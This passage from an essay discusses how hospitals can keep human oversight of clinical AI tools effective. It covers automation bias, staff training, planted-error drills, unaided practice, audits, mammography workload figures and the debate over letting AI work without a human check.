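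A recorded judgement also doesn't preserve the doubt behind it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents could revise their first reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Some changed only their confidence, mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. For example, a resident who was uneasy about a shadow might keep the grade "benign" but feel reassured and no longer ask a colleague.

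Another option is to withhold the advice that is most likely to mislead. *From model failure to system harm*, a September 2026 paper, mentions suppressing some AI recommendations to reduce automation bias. This works only if the software can identify its doubtful recommendations, so it has the same weakness as the traffic light.

Judging an image before seeing the AI's output adds no work if somebody was going to read the whole image anyway, but it removes the benefit of a tool that a hospital bought to avoid that reading. With an ambient scribe, writing the note first would defeat the purpose, but a doctor could jot down the two or three most important facts and look for them in the draft. That would take seconds and might expose an omission.

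### Training without a comparison group

The two ChatGPT trials with planted errors could not test whether training remedies a lack of competence, because they included no untrained doctors. Everyone had completed 20 hours of training in the first trial and at least ten in the nudge trial. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) piloted a shorter programme for second-year medical students, consisting of a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by an exercise with a chatbot.

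A proper test would randomly assign doctors to take the course before or after the experiment, then give them all the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Judging by the spread of scores in the nudge trial, about 50 doctors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the nudge's. The researchers should report results for right and wrong advice separately, because a course that taught doctors to reject everything would also help them catch planted errors.

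Experience with a tool may not replace training. The experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (July 2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The physicians only had to decide whether to give a treatment, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, so they may have assumed it was reliable. Doctors with a fuller picture of each patient might learn faster, but hospitals can't assume they would.

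Training 100 staff for 20 hours each takes 2,000 hours. The screening tool in the earlier example saves about 297 hours of reading per 10,000 patients, so it would have to screen about 67,000 patients to save that much time. Teaching staff where one tool fails would take much less time. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study in which examiners sometimes changed correct decisions after wrong AI guidance, suggests short modules or case-based tutorials before people use a tool.

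### Planted errors in everyday work

Staff who almost never see an AI error have little reason to look for one. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors. A hospital would secretly alter an AI tool's output, see whether the user noticed, and stop the error before it reached a patient. Companies already test employees with fake scam emails in much the same way.

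In the medical example, a doctor uses AI to draft replies to patients. The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant and assesses the risk, then runs the drill, checks for harm and helps anyone who missed the mistake. People who miss an error would first get a warning, and those who keep missing errors would take a course. If many people fail the drill, the organisation should consider changing the work or removing the tool.

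Hunter and colleagues report no trial of these drills. They acknowledge that a drill could coincide with an emergency, make staff anxious, or lead some to reject good advice or switch to unmonitored AI tools. Drills in a training environment are safer but less realistic, because people who know they are being tested may check more carefully.

A failed drill also doesn't prove over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A junior doctor might have missed the same fracture without AI. To tell the difference, the hospital could show the case without AI output to a random half of the staff. If this half finds the fracture much more often than the half shown a false "normal", the AI output is misleading staff. If both halves miss it, staff need training in reading X-rays.

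Drills would measure *h*, the share of a tool's misses that staff catch, which is rarely available from ordinary records. They can't measure it precisely for one person. A radiologist who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Results from a whole department would be more useful and feel less like a trap for individuals.

### Practice with the tool switched off

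*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. At Banner Health, a US hospital system, every AI tool goes through a scrutiny process before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). These reports show that managers take the problem seriously, but not that the safeguards work.

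Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, was less worried. He had once feared that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but he said the technology improved over 15 to 20 years until they no longer needed to. That is a good argument for letting some skills go, but staff still need to be able to read scans for as long as they are supposed to check the software that reads them.

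Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, recommend measuring unaided competence and simulating failures such as corrupted data, wrong prompts and broken devices. They say nobody has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in cardiac surgery, so these recommendations are a precaution. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that practice alone may not be enough.

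Practising without the tool on current patients could harm them. In the earlier example, staff who check a good tool carefully miss two of every 100 patients with the disease, while staff working alone miss 20. If staff read one case in ten without the tool, they miss an average of 3.8, almost double. Practising on old scans with known diagnoses avoids this risk. Reading 30 scans at two minutes each takes an hour, and the results also show whether a reader's unaided performance is slipping. On current cases, staff can read each scan themselves before turning the tool on.

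### Audits and counts of overruled advice

Auditing cleared cases with the methods described earlier can restore lost oversight, but it doesn't make staff check more carefully unless they learn the results.

*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends that hospitals set up structured procedures for overriding high-risk systems. It presents these as best practice rather than as the result of a trial. Software can easily count overrides, but a drop in overrides is as ambiguous as a drop in edits to AI drafts.

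Drills with planted errors could help a manager interpret a fall in how often staff overrule the tool. If staff still catch as many planted errors as before, the tool has probably improved. If they catch fewer, they have probably stopped checking. A manager would need both measures to tell these explanations apart, but the combination is untested.

### The time that checking takes back

A Spanish breast screening trial applied two reading strategies to the same 31,301 women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that standard double reading took 62,602 readings. In the other strategy, AI labelled 19,917 low-risk examinations normal with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read each of the remaining 11,384. That took 22,768 readings, or 63.6% fewer, and the entire saving came from the examinations that no radiologist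 read.

All 39,834 readings saved come from omitting the two readings that each cleared woman would otherwise have had. The saving would fall to 32% if one radiologist rechecked every cleared examination, and to zero if two did.

The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading, but recalled 14.8% more women for further tests. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, concluded that a partly automated service is feasible. Every woman in the trial also had standard double reading, so none relied on the AI alone. A service that adopted the strategy would lose that protection and would need to follow the cleared women to count cancers that both strategies had missed.

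### Removing the human check

Some doctors argue that AI should do certain tasks without a human check. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania, the investor Vinod Khosla and colleagues argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests. They wrote that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding people to correct it is likely to make the results worse. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that as AI improves, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be wrong.

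The arithmetic supports this if all errors count equally. The tool in the earlier example clears 8,920 people, ten of them wrongly, so its "normal" results are 99.9% correct. Suppose a doctor who rechecks them catches eight of the ten but also wrongly recalls one in 200 of the healthy people. That adds about 45 errors and removes eight. But the 45 people have an unnecessary test, while the eight get treatment for a disease they would not have known about. Many hospitals would accept that exchange if they had the 297 hours for rechecking. The argument against checking is stronger when staff can cancel a tool's correct warnings, as the London arbitrators did for 93 women with cancer.

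A rushed check is easier to give up. The doctor with 20 seconds per scan may catch almost nothing, yet managers can take her signature as proof that they don't need an audit. If the hospital openly let the tool clear scans alone and used her 50 hours to link results to later diagnoses, it would probably learn about failures sooner. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that having a clinician present is not enough unless they have the knowledge, mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene.

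In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed that AI handle some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest (summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, 2025). They thought neither full automation nor constant AI assistance was best, and wanted pilots that measured patient outcomes. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues likewise recommend setting the amount of oversight for each tool, and increasing automation only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

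Topol nevertheless called the claim that AI may outperform doctors "unproven", because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that few did, and attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. Southwick also notes that two of the paper's authors, Khosla and his son Neal, have business interests in AI. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal runs a virtual primary care company.

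In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better performance on a task doesn't always help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't show how AI would do alone, but its result is a reason for hospitals to measure recoveries and missed diseases before removing a check.

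Other objections would remain even if AI performed better. In its new framework, the American Medical Association insists that doctors stay central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome of a treatment decision, however accurate it becomes (UVA Research News, 2026, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*).

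This objection is stronger for a choice between surgery and medicine, which depends on what the patient wants, than for sorting screening images. For screening images, a named clinician could take responsibility for the tool's results across all patients instead of signing off each one. She would need the patients' later diagnoses, time to study them and the power to stop the tool.
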